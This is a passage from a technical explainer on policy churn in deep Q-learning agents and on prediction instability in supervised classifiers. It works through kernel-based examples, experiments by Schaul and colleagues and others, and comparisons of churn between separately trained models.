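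$$k(\bar s,b;\,s,a) = \mathbb{1}[a=b]\;\phi(\bar s)^\top\phi(s) \;+\; w_b^\top J(\bar s)\,J(s)^\top w_a$$

The first part comes from the last layer. It is the dot product from the linear example, and it is zero unless the two actions are the same. The second part comes from the hidden layers, which all actions share, so training on left usually changes the value of right too, even in the same state.

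A network with one hidden unit can show how an update in one state changes the preferred action in another. Let the input be 1 in state A and 2 in state B, the hidden weight 1, and the output weights 0.5 for left and 0.55 for right. In B, left has a value of 1.00 and right has a value of 1.10. The agent trains on (A, left) with an error of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The output weight for left rises to 0.6, and the hidden weight rises to 1.05.

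In B, left is now worth $0.6\times 1.05\times 2 = 1.26$ and has become the greedy action. Right has risen to 1.155, although the agent did not train on right in any state. The shared layer raised both values, which offset part of left's gain over right. With more hidden units, the layer can also raise one action's value while lowering the other's.

The first-order formula predicts 1.25 for left, slightly less than the true 1.26. The missing 0.01 comes from the two weights changing at once, and it grows with the square of the step size. The linear case has no such remainder. Achiam and colleagues list overly large steps as one way for deep Q-learning to fail, because the actual change in the values may then have little to do with the change needed to correct the errors.

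The update also changed the kernel between (B, left) and (A, left) from 2.5 to 2.925, so another error of the same size would move left's value in B about 17% further. In a linear agent the kernel never changes, so one could work out in advance which states each transition will affect, but in a deep network the kernel changes during training.

The optimiser complicates the formula further. DoubleDQN uses RMSProp, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so some weights count for more in the kernel than others. R2D2 uses Adam, which also has momentum, so part of each step comes from earlier batches.

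An update to one action's value in an ordinary Q-network leaves the output weights of the other actions untouched but can change their values, as the one-unit network shows. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* says instead that the other actions' values are untouched. *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning* (2022) calls it unclear how DQN generalises across similar actions, given that the network's only input is the state.

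In theory, the coupling between outputs disappears in very wide networks. *Deep Q-learning* (2022) notes that, as the width goes to infinity, a network with $n$ outputs behaves like $n$ networks trained separately. The kernel also stops changing in this limit. Real agents have finite networks, so their outputs are coupled and their kernels change, and the size of each effect has to be measured.

The evidence is mixed on which layers matter most for churn. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) updated the last layer and the layers below it separately on Cart-pole, a small balancing task, and found much higher interference from the last layer. On Atari, Schaul and colleagues found that policy change dropped sharply when only the last layer could train, which suggests that the hidden layers matter for churn. The two studies used different tasks and measures,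 and the first didn't count switched actions.

Some designs deliberately make an update to one action change the values of the others. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, split each Q-value into a baseline shared by all actions in a state and a residual for each action. A fixed layer with no trainable weights computes the baseline from the average of the residuals. In the tabular version with four actions and the default setting, an error of 1 and a step size of 0.1 raise the trained action's value by 0.7 and each of the others by 0.6. The trained action still gains only 0.1 on the others, the same as in ordinary Q-learning. In DQN, the layer also increased the action gaps, which should make changes of preferred action rarer if the noise stays the same.

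### Switching without a trend

So far, each switch has come from one update. A variant of the linear agent example shows why switching can continue for millions of updates. In this variant, the reward for going left in A is random. The estimate for (A, left) is correct on average, but every sampled target is either 1 above or 1 below the true value. In B, the estimate for right is 0.02 higher than the estimate for left.

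After a high target, the estimate for left in B rises by 0.1, and left becomes the greedy action there. If the next target is low, the error is −1.125, because the first update has already raised the estimate in A by 0.125. The estimate for left in B then falls by 0.1125, and left is no longer greedy. If high and low targets keep alternating, the greedy action in B switches at every update, while the estimate for (A, left) stays near its true value. If the targets come in random order, the switches are irregular. A step size that shrank towards zero would eventually end the switches, but DoubleDQN keeps its step size fixed.

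Random rewards are one source of this noise, but it also arises in Atari games, which are nearly deterministic, because a batch of 32 transitions is a tiny sample of the buffer. One batch may contain mostly transitions that raise the value of left in some distant state, and the next may contain mostly transitions that lower it. The targets also jump when the agent refreshes its target network. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) extended the kernel analysis to training with changing batches and periodically updated targets. They found that the choice and order of the batches strongly affect the network's final output, even in the infinite-width limit, where the kernel is constant.

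A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often the greedy action switches. Suppose two actions in a state, left and right, have equal true values, and the difference between their estimated values fluctuates around zero with a normal distribution. If the correlation between this difference before and after one update is $\rho$, the greedy action switches with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Even with $\rho = 0.95$, it switches at about 10% of updates.

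If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further update, the chance that the greedy action differs from the original one is 38% after 20 updates and levels off at 50%. R2D2's measured policy change also rises fast and then plateaus. Real states have more than two actions and many of them aren't close to a tie, so the resemblance is only suggestive. But a steady trend from worse actions to better ones would look different, since a state whose greedy action had switched would tend to keep the new one.

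Under this model, switches should be common where the action gap is small compared with the noise, and rare where it is much larger. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that mistakes about the best action do little harm in the first case, because the actions are nearly equally good, and rarely happen in the second. Noise harms the greedy policy most when it is about as large as the gap and neither is small.

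Schaul and colleagues propose that churn results from a non-linear function approximator, in which any update can affect all states and actions, combined with a very noisy learning process. Noise would disturb only the states in the batch if the approximator didn't spread updates to other states. Without the noise, updates would still change values elsewhere, but little would keep reversing those changes.

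### Large policy change without a network

Policies can also change in other ways. Schaul and colleagues give two small examples, without a network or noise, in which the greedy action switches at every step.

The two-armed bandit with alternating updates was described earlier for two equally good actions. If the actions differ slightly in value, the greedy action eventually stops switching, but only after many switches. With the same starting estimates and step size as before, but the second action worth 0.999 instead of 1, it switches 45 times before the agent settles on the first action. If the step size, the difference between the starting estimates and the difference between the true values are all ten times smaller, it switches 477 times. Shrinking all three further can therefore make the cumulative policy change arbitrarily large, even though one action is better.

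This can't account for most of the switching in a deep agent, because in the bandit an update changes only the values being trained. If a DoubleDQN agent worked the same way, each update could change the preferred action in at most 32 states, but the actual number is in the tens of thousands.

The other example has no gradual updates either. From the first state, a green action leads into one chain of states and a blue action leads into another, while a red action never earns a reward. The agent starts with a policy that always picks red, then switches to the greedy policy, which moves along the chains and collects their rewards. The agent calculates the exact value of this new policy by repeated sweeps, each of which includes rewards one step further along the chains.

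For example, let the green chain pay 1, 0, 2, 0 and the blue chain 0, 2, 0, 2, with no discounting. The values of the two actions in the first state are then:

| Sweep | Green | Blue | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | green |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | blue |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | green |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | blue |

The greedy action in this state changes at every sweep, starting with the change from red to green, and longer chains would produce more changes. Every sweep is a correct step in evaluating one fixed policy, so a high rate of policy change isn't by itself a sign of approximation error or noise. Some of it may come from the task itself.

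But this happens only when the rewards are arranged in just the right way, and the switching stops when the sweeps reach the end of the chains. The switching is also too slow to explain DoubleDQN's figures. Each sweep uses the values from the previous one, and the nearest equivalent in DoubleDQN is a refresh of the target network, which happens about 1,700 times in a run. If all the estimates moved smoothly and at the same pace towards fixed targets, the lead between any two actions could change at most once between refreshes. Each pair of actions could then swap places at most about 1,700 times in a state, far fewer than the million or so switches that DoubleDQN makes.

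An older explanation is policy oscillation. If the function approximator can't represent a policy's value function accurately, the closest approximation may make a different policy greedy. Approximating that policy's value function may then make the first policy greedy again, in which case the agent cycles between the two indefinitely. Schaul and colleagues doubt that this happens in their agents, because the networks should be large enough to represent the value functions reasonably well. If limited capacity were the cause, deeper networks should also churn less, but in their experiments deeper networks generally churned more.

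## Which parts of the training set-up cause churn

Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of churn by removing them from their agents one at a time and measuring the policy change again. One possible cause is policy oscillation, which requires a loop in which the current policy determines which values the agent learns, and those values determine the next policy. If this loop caused churn, breaking it should let the greedy policy settle.

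### Policy oscillation in a two-state example

In state 1, an agent can stay and earn a reward of 1, or go to state 2 and earn nothing. From state 2 it always returns to state 1, without a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to stay forever, which makes state 1 worth 10 and state 2 worth 9. But suppose the agent estimates both values with a single weight $w$, with $V(1) = w$ and $V(2) = 2w$.

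The agent starts by always staying. It only visits state 1, so the best fit is $w = 10$, which sets the value of state 2 at 20. Going is now worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ and staying only $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so the agent switches to going. That policy earns nothing, so the best fit becomes $w = 0$. Staying is now worth 1 and going 0, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever, even without noise. If the values were stored in a table instead, state 2 would have its correct value of 9, and the agent would keep staying.

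Staying is greedy when $w$ is below $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, and going is greedy above that. Schaul and colleagues take this division from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who group all value functions with the same greedy policy into a "greedy region". In the example, fitting the values of either region's policy puts $w$ in the other region.

If the agent instead moves $w$ in small steps, $w$ rises past 1.11, falls back below it, and rises again. If the steps also shrink over time, $w$ converges to 1.11 while the greedy action keeps switching. The survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this "chattering" and warns that the policies in such a cycle are not guaranteed to be good; in this example, one of the two policies earns no reward.

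Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* describes oscillation as overshooting. Some actor-critic methods gradually shift probability towards actions with higher estimated values. Wagner proves that a greedy update is the limit of such a shift as the step size goes to infinity. In the example, a gradual method would stop at a mixture of staying and going where $w = 1.11$ and both actions have the same estimated value. The greedy method can't represent a mixture, so it jumps from one side to the other.

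Much of the theory concerns linear approximators. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that builds its targets from the action the agent actually takes next. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proved that SARSA's weights may oscillate within a bounded region but cannot diverge. Zhang, Laroche and Tachet des Combes's *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* later worked out how fast a version of the algorithm reaches such a region. For methods with ε-greedy exploration, Gopalan and Thoppe's *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (2022) gave a general framework that covers oscillation, chattering and convergence to different policies on different runs, possibly including the worst policy.

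The size of the networks is only a weak argument against oscillation in deep agents, because what matters is their accuracy relative to the action gap. In the Seaquest measurements described earlier, that gap was only about 0.3% of the state value, so a network accurate to within 1% could still rank the actions wrongly. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation* (2020) also shows related failures with neural networks, both with and without bootstrapped targets. An experiment that Schaul and colleagues ran for a different purpose provides better evidence against oscillation.

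### Learning from a frozen policy

In normal training, a change in the policy changes the data, which may then change the policy again. Schaul and colleagues tested whether this feedback drives churn by using the "forked tandem" set-up from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021). A DoubleDQN agent trains normally for 50 million frames, a quarter of a full run, and then splits into two copies. One copy stops learning but keeps playing, and its games fill the replay buffer. The other copy keeps learning from that buffer but no longer plays, so changes in its policy don't affect the data.

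Churn stayed high after the split in this experiment, which suggests that changing data is not its main cause. The experiment covered five games with three seeds each.

The learning copy still used bootstrapped targets, which change as its own target network changes. Schaul and colleagues removed these too by training on Monte Carlo returns, the discounted rewards that the frozen copy went on to collect. This made the task ordinary regression with fixed but noisy targets. The level of churn was similar to that with Q-learning updates.

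Training on the frozen copy's returns also removes the feedback loop that policy oscillation needs. In the two-state example, the returns of a frozen "stay" policy would pull $w$ up to 10 and hold it there, so the greedy action would switch to "go" once and never switch back. Oscillation therefore can't sustain churn in this set-up. Since the amount of churn hardly changed, oscillation is unlikely to be its main cause in normal training.

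Ostrovski and colleagues found, however, that the forked learner's score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good player's weights and trained on that player's games. Training on Monte Carlo returns didn't prevent the collapse. They attribute the collapse to extrapolation. With ε = 0.01 and 18 actions, the frozen policy tries any particular non-greedy action in a given state about once in 1,800 visits, so the values of those actions depend mostly on side effects of other updates. An agent that plays its own games will eventually try an action it overrates and correct the estimate. When a second learner generated half of its training data itself, it did as well as the first.

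Some of the churn in the forked learner may therefore come from unchecked drift in the values of untried actions, which would be less of a problem in normal training. The experiments show that neither changing data nor bootstrapped targets are necessary for high churn. It is still unclear how much each adds in an ordinary run.

Ostrovski and colleagues also trained pairs of DoubleDQN networks that started from different random weights but saw identical batches in the same order. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 Atari games, which is within the range expected from random picks. They gave similar values to the playing agent's preferred actions and disagreed mostly about the values of the other actions. So the data don't determine the ranking of actions in most states, and a small change to the network should be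 enough to alter it.

### Freezing the lower layers

In another set of runs, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN's five-layer network normally for 50 million frames, then froze all but the top one to four layers. Churn tended to be higher when more layers could still train. By far the largest difference was between training only the output layer, where churn was low, and training at least one more layer.

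When only the output layer is trained, the network is a linear approximator on fixed features. Updates still affect other states, because the features of different screens overlap, and the batches are as small as before. So shared weights and noisy batches are apparently not enough to cause the usual level of churn. Schaul and colleagues conclude that the non-linear layers matter.

Linearity is a plausible explanation for the drop in churn, but the experiment also reduced the number of trainable weights. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the output layer has at most about 9,000 weights and the layer below it has about 1.6 million, or 95% of the whole network. The kernel from the previous section is a sum over all trainable weights, so freezing the lower four layers removes nearly all of its terms. The drop in churn could therefore partly reflect smaller changes in the outputs. A run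 with a larger step size for the output layer, chosen so that the trained values move as far as before, would separate the two effects.

Ostrovski and colleagues saw a similar pattern in scores. When the passive learner shared its lower layers with the playing agent and trained only its own output layer, it performed about as well as the playing agent. On the balancing task CartPole, the gap between the playing agent and the passive learner was larger with deeper networks and smaller with wider ones. Both groups suspect that deep networks generalise too freely from actions in their training data to actions outside it.

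### Redundant actions

Many Atari games ignore some of the 18 joystick actions or treat several as the same. If churn consisted mainly of switches between these equivalent actions, it would be harmless and not very interesting, and it should be more common in games that have more of them.

Schaul and colleagues found that churn was similar across games with very different numbers of useful actions, and that giving the agent all 18 actions in every game made little difference. The second comparison is rough because it used different agents, R2D2 with all 18 actions and DoubleDQN with only the useful ones.

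They also recorded which actions R2D2 switched between. In Pong, each of the 18 actions moves the paddle up, moves it down or leaves it still, but the switches didn't follow these three groups. They then gave R2D2 three copies of every action, 54 in total, without marking which ones were copies. If the agent had learned that the copies were equivalent, it should have switched mainly between copies of the same action, but it didn't.

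The test with copies is convincing evidence that duplicate actions don't explain the churn, but it doesn't show that the agent switches between actions with very different values. In many states, moving left and moving right lead to almost the same score. A count, over all states, of which actions replace which would miss these near-ties because they involve different pairs of actions in different states. In CATCH, where Schaul and colleagues could calculate the true values, most of the late changes were in states where the choice of action matters little.

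### Small action gaps

If churn comes from small errors reversing the order of nearly equal estimates, widening the gaps between the estimates should reduce it. Schaul and colleagues tested this with Advantage Learning, a change to the training target that Bellemare and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Baird. The target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - \beta\left[\max_{b} Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

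where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is zero for the greedy action and positive for every other action, so it lowers only the values of actions that are already behind.

For example, let the best action be worth 1.00, its rival 0.96, and $\beta = 0.9$. The first target for the rival is $0.96 - 0.9 \times 0.04 = 0.924$. This widens the gap to 0.076, so the next target is about 0.892, and the rival's value eventually settles at 0.60. In general, the gap grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, here from 0.04 to 0.4. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the value of the best action stays correct. If two actions are tied, the gap remains zero.

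In five Atari games, Advantage Learning increased the action gaps and substantially reduced churn. Among runs with the same algorithm, churn also tended to be lower where the gaps were larger. Small gaps are therefore part of the explanation, as the switching condition in the previous section suggests. But a small gap doesn't change the estimates, so something else must change them enough to reverse their order.

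The result also doesn't distinguish between noise and policy oscillation as explanations. *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes oscillation to large, error-prone updates combined with a restricted set of policies, and lists gap-increasing methods among the remedies.

### Component tests in a later agent

In BTR, Clark and colleagues measured both churn and action gaps, and removed several components besides the two mentioned earlier. All figures are for Phoenix at the end of training.

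| Version of BTR | Average action gap | States switched by one update (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.282 | 3.8% (3.3–4.2) |
| Without Munchausen learning | 0.055 | 11.0% (10.2–11.7) |
| Without implicit quantile networks | 0.180 | 0.5% (0.5–0.5) |
| Without spectral normalisation | 0.274 | 3.3% (2.9–3.6) |
| Without the Impala network | 0.215 | 4.5% (3.9–5.0) |
| Without max-pooling | 0.264 | 4.2% (3.7–4.7) |

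The Munchausen result agrees well with the Advantage Learning experiment, and the two methods are closely related. Munchausen learning adds $\beta\tau \ln \pi(a|s)$ to the target, where $\pi$ is a softmax policy with temperature $\tau$. For such a policy,

$$\tau \ln \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - \tau \ln \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}$$

and when $\tau$ is small, the last term is close to $\max_b Q(s,b)$. The bonus is then nearly the same as the correction in Advantage Learning. BTR uses $\tau = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.9$. Without the bonus, the average gap is only a fifth as large and churn almost triples.

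Implicit quantile networks don't fit this pattern. Removing them made the gaps about a third smaller, which should have increased churn, but churn fell by a factor of more than seven. So gap size alone doesn't determine churn. These networks estimate an action's value from randomly drawn points of the reward distribution, which probably makes the estimates noisier. The random draws could also affect the measurement, because if the networks before and after the update use different draws, the preferred action can switch even when the weights have barely changed.

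The other components made little difference. Churn was slightly lower without spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input and so might have been expected to reduce the spread of updates to other states. Measured churn rose slightly when DQN's older three-layer design replaced the Impala network, a deep convolutional network with residual blocks. If depth were the main factor, churn should have fallen. However, the intervals for this change overlap, and the agent without Impala played far worse (about 21,000 points instead of 330,000), so its churn may have been high for other reasons.

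Max-pooling cuts BTR's weights by 77%, but BTR had about the same churn with and without it. This counts against any simple link between churn and the number of weights, including the alternative reading of the frozen-layer experiment, although the difference in that experiment was much larger.

These results come from one game at one point in training, so they may not hold for other games or at other points. Still, the two components with large effects both change what the network learns to predict, which the Atari experiments with DoubleDQN didn't vary much.

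### From a table to a DQN-like agent in CATCH

Atari agents have too many parts to add one by one, so Schaul and colleagues also built a series of agents for CATCH. The first uses exact value iteration and has a cumulative policy change of only 0.09. The second uses tabular Q-learning with a step size of 0.1. The third and fourth use Q-learning with one and three hidden layers, respectively. The last is a DQN-like agent with three hidden layers, a replay buffer of 1,000 transitions and batches of 32.

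For each variant, they measured the cumulative policy change until the agent played perfectly and the average change per update after that, using 100 seeds. Of all the factors they varied, using a neural network instead of a table was by far the most closely associated with high policy change. They also trained the DQN-like agent with plain gradient descent, RMSProp and Adam, and trained a network directly on the correct Q-values, but none of these choices mattered as much.

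In CATCH, widening the hidden layers from 50 to 200 units increased policy change in the DQN-like agent but reduced it in the three-layer agent that learned from single transitions. Schaul and colleagues later cite the higher churn of wider networks as evidence against policy oscillation, although only one of these two agents showed it. They reason that a larger network should represent values more accurately.

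Each agent in the series has its own learning rate and other settings, tuned to make it learn quickly. Neighbouring agents therefore often differ in more than one respect, which makes the series harder to interpret. For example, the three-layer agent uses a step size of 0.1 on single transitions, while the DQN-like agent with the same optimiser uses 0.01 on batches of 32. The series also has no linear agent, because a linear function of the CATCH screen can't represent the optimal values. It shows the effect of replacing a table with a non-linear network, but can't separate the effect of non-linearity from the effect of sharing weights.

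### Does churn need both a network and noise?

Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that churn needs both a non-linear approximator and a noisy learning process. The noise can come from small batches, large learning rates, random targets, changing data or targets, or data that contain some actions much more often than others.

There is a good case that the function approximator contributes to churn, since noise in a table can only affect the entries in the batch. The approximator doesn't strictly have to be non-linear, because the linear agent in the previous section kept switching its preferred action in a state outside the batch. The frozen-layer experiment suggests that non-linearity makes churn much more common in practice, though the doubt about the number of trainable weights still applies.

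There is less evidence that noise is necessary. None of the Atari experiments reduced only the noise. Training on Monte Carlo returns replaced the changing targets with random ones. R2D2's much larger batches would cut the sampling noise about ninefold compared with DoubleDQN if the transitions were independent, yet its churn was only a third lower. This result fits the hypothesis poorly, but R2D2's transitions come in sequences of similar frames, so its noise may have fallen by less, and the two agents differ in many other ways.

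In CATCH, the policy changed less after convergence when Schaul and colleagues lowered the learning rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ over 10,000 steps. This is consistent with noise causing churn, but a smaller learning rate shrinks every change in the network's values, including the useful part, so one would expect fewer switches in the preferred action even without noise.

In the other experiment, Schaul and colleagues trained a classifier to copy the optimal policy. Where several actions were optimal, they either chose one at random or always chose the same one. The classifier's preferred action kept changing with random choices but changed little with consistent ones. Making the choices consistent removes a source of noise without changing the task, but it also changes the gaps between actions. With random choices, the correct output is an exact tie between the optimal actions, while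 with consistent choices, one action should get all the probability. Schaul and colleagues attribute the high churn with random choices to the ties.

The list of noise sources is also so broad that almost any training run has some of them, so the claim is hard to refute. A more direct test would start from one checkpoint and compare two updates of equal length, one computed from 32 transitions and the other from the whole replay buffer. If noise is essential, repeated full-buffer updates should produce far fewer switches, and those switches should rarely reverse.

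## Changing predictions in supervised learning

Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to non-linear networks that use the same weights for every input and to noisy updates from small random batches. Training an image classifier usually involves both. If these were enough to cause high churn, a classifier's top label should switch about as often as a DQN agent's preferred action. We can measure change in the classifier with the same formula used for policy change by treating its inputs as states, its labels as actions, and its label probabilities as its policy.

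### Ten switches per digit

Schaul and colleagues measured how often a network's predictions changed during training on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units, until it misclassified only 2% of the training images, which took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 updates. By then, its predicted label for each test image had changed about 10 times on average.

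A total change of about 10 averages 1% per update if training took 1,000 updates, and 0.1% if it took 10,000. DoubleDQN's average of 9% per update is 9 to 90 times higher, and adds up to a total policy change of about 900 over 10,000 updates.

Schaul and colleagues describe the result as ten label switches per image, but they measured probabilities, so the total also includes gradual changes in confidence. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, and reaching full confidence in the right digit takes a policy change of 0.9. Steady learning therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the total. The rest is probability that moved to a label and later moved away. So the classifier did churn, but much less than the Atari agents.

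The comparison is rough. Softmax policies change more gradually than greedy ones, so a count of top-label switches might give a different figure. Schaul and colleagues also stopped training at 2% error, so their result, which they call preliminary, doesn't show whether labels keep switching once performance plateaus.

### Why classifiers switch less

An image's label stays the same throughout training, while the targets in Q-learning change. But fixed targets aren't enough to prevent churn, since DoubleDQN churned about as much when it trained on Monte Carlo returns.

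A classifier's predictions can also be unstable when its labels are fixed. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network learned every wrong label and then forgot it at least once, but it forgot the same images far less often when they had their original labels. A wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar images, so updates on those images tend to undo what the network learned from it. Stable predictions therefore seem to depend on similar inputs having compatible labels, as well as on each label staying fixed.

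The loss function may also help keep a classifier's predictions stable. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Increasing $p$ reduces the loss even if the correct label is already far ahead, so training keeps widening the margin. Q-learning instead pulls each estimate towards a particular value. If the two best actions are worth almost the same, making the estimates more accurate leaves only a small gap between them.

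With two labels, let $z$ be the network's output for label 1 minus its output for label 2, so that the probability of label 1 is $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ on $z$ adds $\alpha(1-p_1)$ if the correct label is 1 and subtracts $\alpha p_1$ if it is 2. At $z=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the step changes $z$ by 0.05 in either direction, which is enough to decide which label the network predicts.

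If the correct label is always 1, $z$ keeps growing. At $z=3$, $p_1$ is about 0.95 and the step has shrunk to 0.005. Updates on other inputs would have to lower $z$ by more than 3 to switch the predicted label, and those updates also shrink as the network fits the labels of those inputs. If the correct label is instead 1 or 2 at random, $z$ stays near zero, the steps stay large, and the predicted label keeps switching.

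This fits the earlier result from CATCH, where a classifier trained to copy the optimal policy (behavioural cloning) churned much more with random than with consistent tie-breaking. Both versions used the cross-entropy loss. So supervised learning can have high churn too, and this loss widens the margin only where the labels consistently favour one answer.

Schaul and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in value-based learning could add to churn. The agent trains to reduce errors in its values, but its behaviour depends only on their order, so an update can make the values more accurate overall and still put the wrong action first. A classifier doesn't have this mismatch because it trains its label probabilities directly. The behavioural-cloning classifier still churned with random tie-breaking, though, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. IMPALA also trains its action probabilities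 directly, and its policy changed about as much as those of the value-based agents. But its training signal is much noisier than a set of correct labels, so the mismatch could still contribute in DQN.

The best-supported explanation is that nearly every MNIST image has one clearly correct label, while many game states have several actions of nearly equal value. However, none of these experiments changed only the loss. A test could train the MNIST network with squared error, using a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If switches were still rare, the clear labels would matter more than the cross-entropy loss.

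### Examples that a network learns and then forgets

MNIST is an easy dataset, and predictions are less stable on harder ones. Toneva and colleagues counted "forgetting events", in which a network misclassifies a training image that it previously classified correctly. They checked an image only when it came up in a mini-batch, so they probably missed many events. Even so, only 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images were learned and then never forgotten in all five training runs. The figure was 91.7% for MNIST and 75.3% for MNIST with the same pixel shuffle applied to every image. The CIFAR-10 network ended with a test error of only 4%.

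Networks trained with different random seeds tended to forget the same images, and the number of forgetting events per image had a correlation of 0.89 between runs. When Toneva and colleagues applied random updates made from shuffled gradients, the network forgot each image at most twice, so chance doesn't explain the pattern. In normal training, the images forgotten most often had unusual features, such as a truck against a brown background.

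Near-ties can't explain all of this forgetting either. The more often the network forgot an image, the larger the margin tended to be when it misclassified that image (a rank correlation of −0.74). *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) also found that networks had classified many forgotten examples correctly for many epochs (passes through the training data), so those earlier correct answers weren't lucky guesses.

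Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, traced part of the effect to conflicts between examples. An update that reduces the average loss can increase the loss on an individual image if that image's gradient points away from the average gradient. The neural tangent kernel measures this same kind of interference.

In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on 1,000 photographs of house numbers, using all 1,000 for every update. The loss fell steadily and training accuracy reached 100%, but some predictions still flipped from right to wrong along the way. There was no sampling noise from mini-batches, so individual predictions can flip without it. Such noise may still be necessary for the high, sustained rates of churn in DQN.

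Adam and colleagues then adjusted each update to the nearest direction that, to a first approximation, would not increase the loss on any image. This prevented many flips from right to wrong, mostly after about 6,000 epochs, when the number of flips under ordinary gradient descent began to rise rapidly.

Some flips remained, because a prediction can become wrong even while its loss falls. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.39 and 0.21. If an update changes these to 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15, the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.87, but the top label is now wrong. This requires at least three labels, because with only two, raising the correct label's probability lowers the other's.

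### Predictive churn between separately trained models

Engineers who retrain or replace a model often care more about how the new version differs from the old one than about switches during training. Predictive churn is the share of inputs on which two trained classifiers, $h_A$ and $h_B$, predict different labels:

$$C(h_A,h_B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[h_A(x_i)\neq h_B(x_i)\right]$$

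Predictive churn has the same formula as the average policy change between two greedy policies. But the two models may be thousands of updates apart or come from separate runs, so it isn't comparable to the 9% average policy change per update in DoubleDQN.

When two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing a model that has 90% accuracy with one that has 91%. In the best case, the new model corrects 1% of the predictions and changes no others, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, the two models make their errors on different inputs, and churn is 10% + 9% = 19%. If there are two labels and the errors are independent, churn is about 17%, close to the maximum.

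In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured churn between ordinary training runs. They trained a network ten times on each of five image datasets, varying only random elements such as the initial weights and the order of the batches.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Churn between runs | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
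| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 53.5% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 78.1% |

Accuracy hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point on every dataset. Churn was well below its upper limit, so the networks shared many of their errors. Churn differed widely between ImageNet and CIFAR-100, even though accuracy on the two was similar. All these churn figures are far below the disagreement of more than 75% between pairs of DoubleDQN networks trained on identical data.

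In a separate test with a smaller CIFAR-10 network, churn was 8.0% when all the random elements varied. Using the same initial weights reduced it to 5.7%, while using the same batches in the same order made almost no difference. With both fixed, churn was zero on CPUs but still 3.7% on GPUs, whose calculations can vary slightly from run to run. The weights had diverged within 100 steps. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that training is extremely sensitive to small disturbances near initialisation, but soon becomes robust to disturbances much larger than the usual training noise.

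Bhojanapalli and colleagues also proved a counterpart to the switching condition for Q-values. Two models can predict different labels for an input only if the total absolute difference between their label probabilities exceeds the smaller of the two models' margins, where a margin is the gap between a model's top two probabilities. This suggests reducing churn by widening the margins or bringing the models' probabilities closer together. On ImageNet, an extra loss term that increased the network's confidence reduced churn only from 15.2% to 14.9%. Training two networks side by side, with a penalty for differences between their probabilities, reduced it to 11.5%, even though it made the networks less confident. Wider margins may still matter within a single run, where successive versions of a network are much more alike.

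Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured the churn caused by adding training data. Using census, credit and mortgage records, they compared a network trained on part of each dataset with one trained on all of it. Churn was 4.2% to 5.8% when the first network had half the data, and 0.7% to 2.9% when it had 95%. A version designed to estimate its own uncertainty had higher churn in the half-data comparison, at 6.7% to 12%.

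Retraining the original model several times revealed many of the unstable cases before the update, because the equally good versions disagreed on them. For the standard network, this method flagged 73% to 85% of the predictions that changed in the small update and 47% to 68% of those in the large one. Checkpoints from a single training run may also help identify unstable cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) scores each input by how often earlier checkpoints disagree with the final label, so that a system can decline to answer the least stable cases.

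More flexible models seem less consistent. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compared repeated training runs on clinical data and found that neural networks' risk estimates for the same patient varied more than those of logistic regression, a linear method. Decisions changed mainly for patients whose estimated risk was close to the decision threshold.

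### Language models during training and between releases

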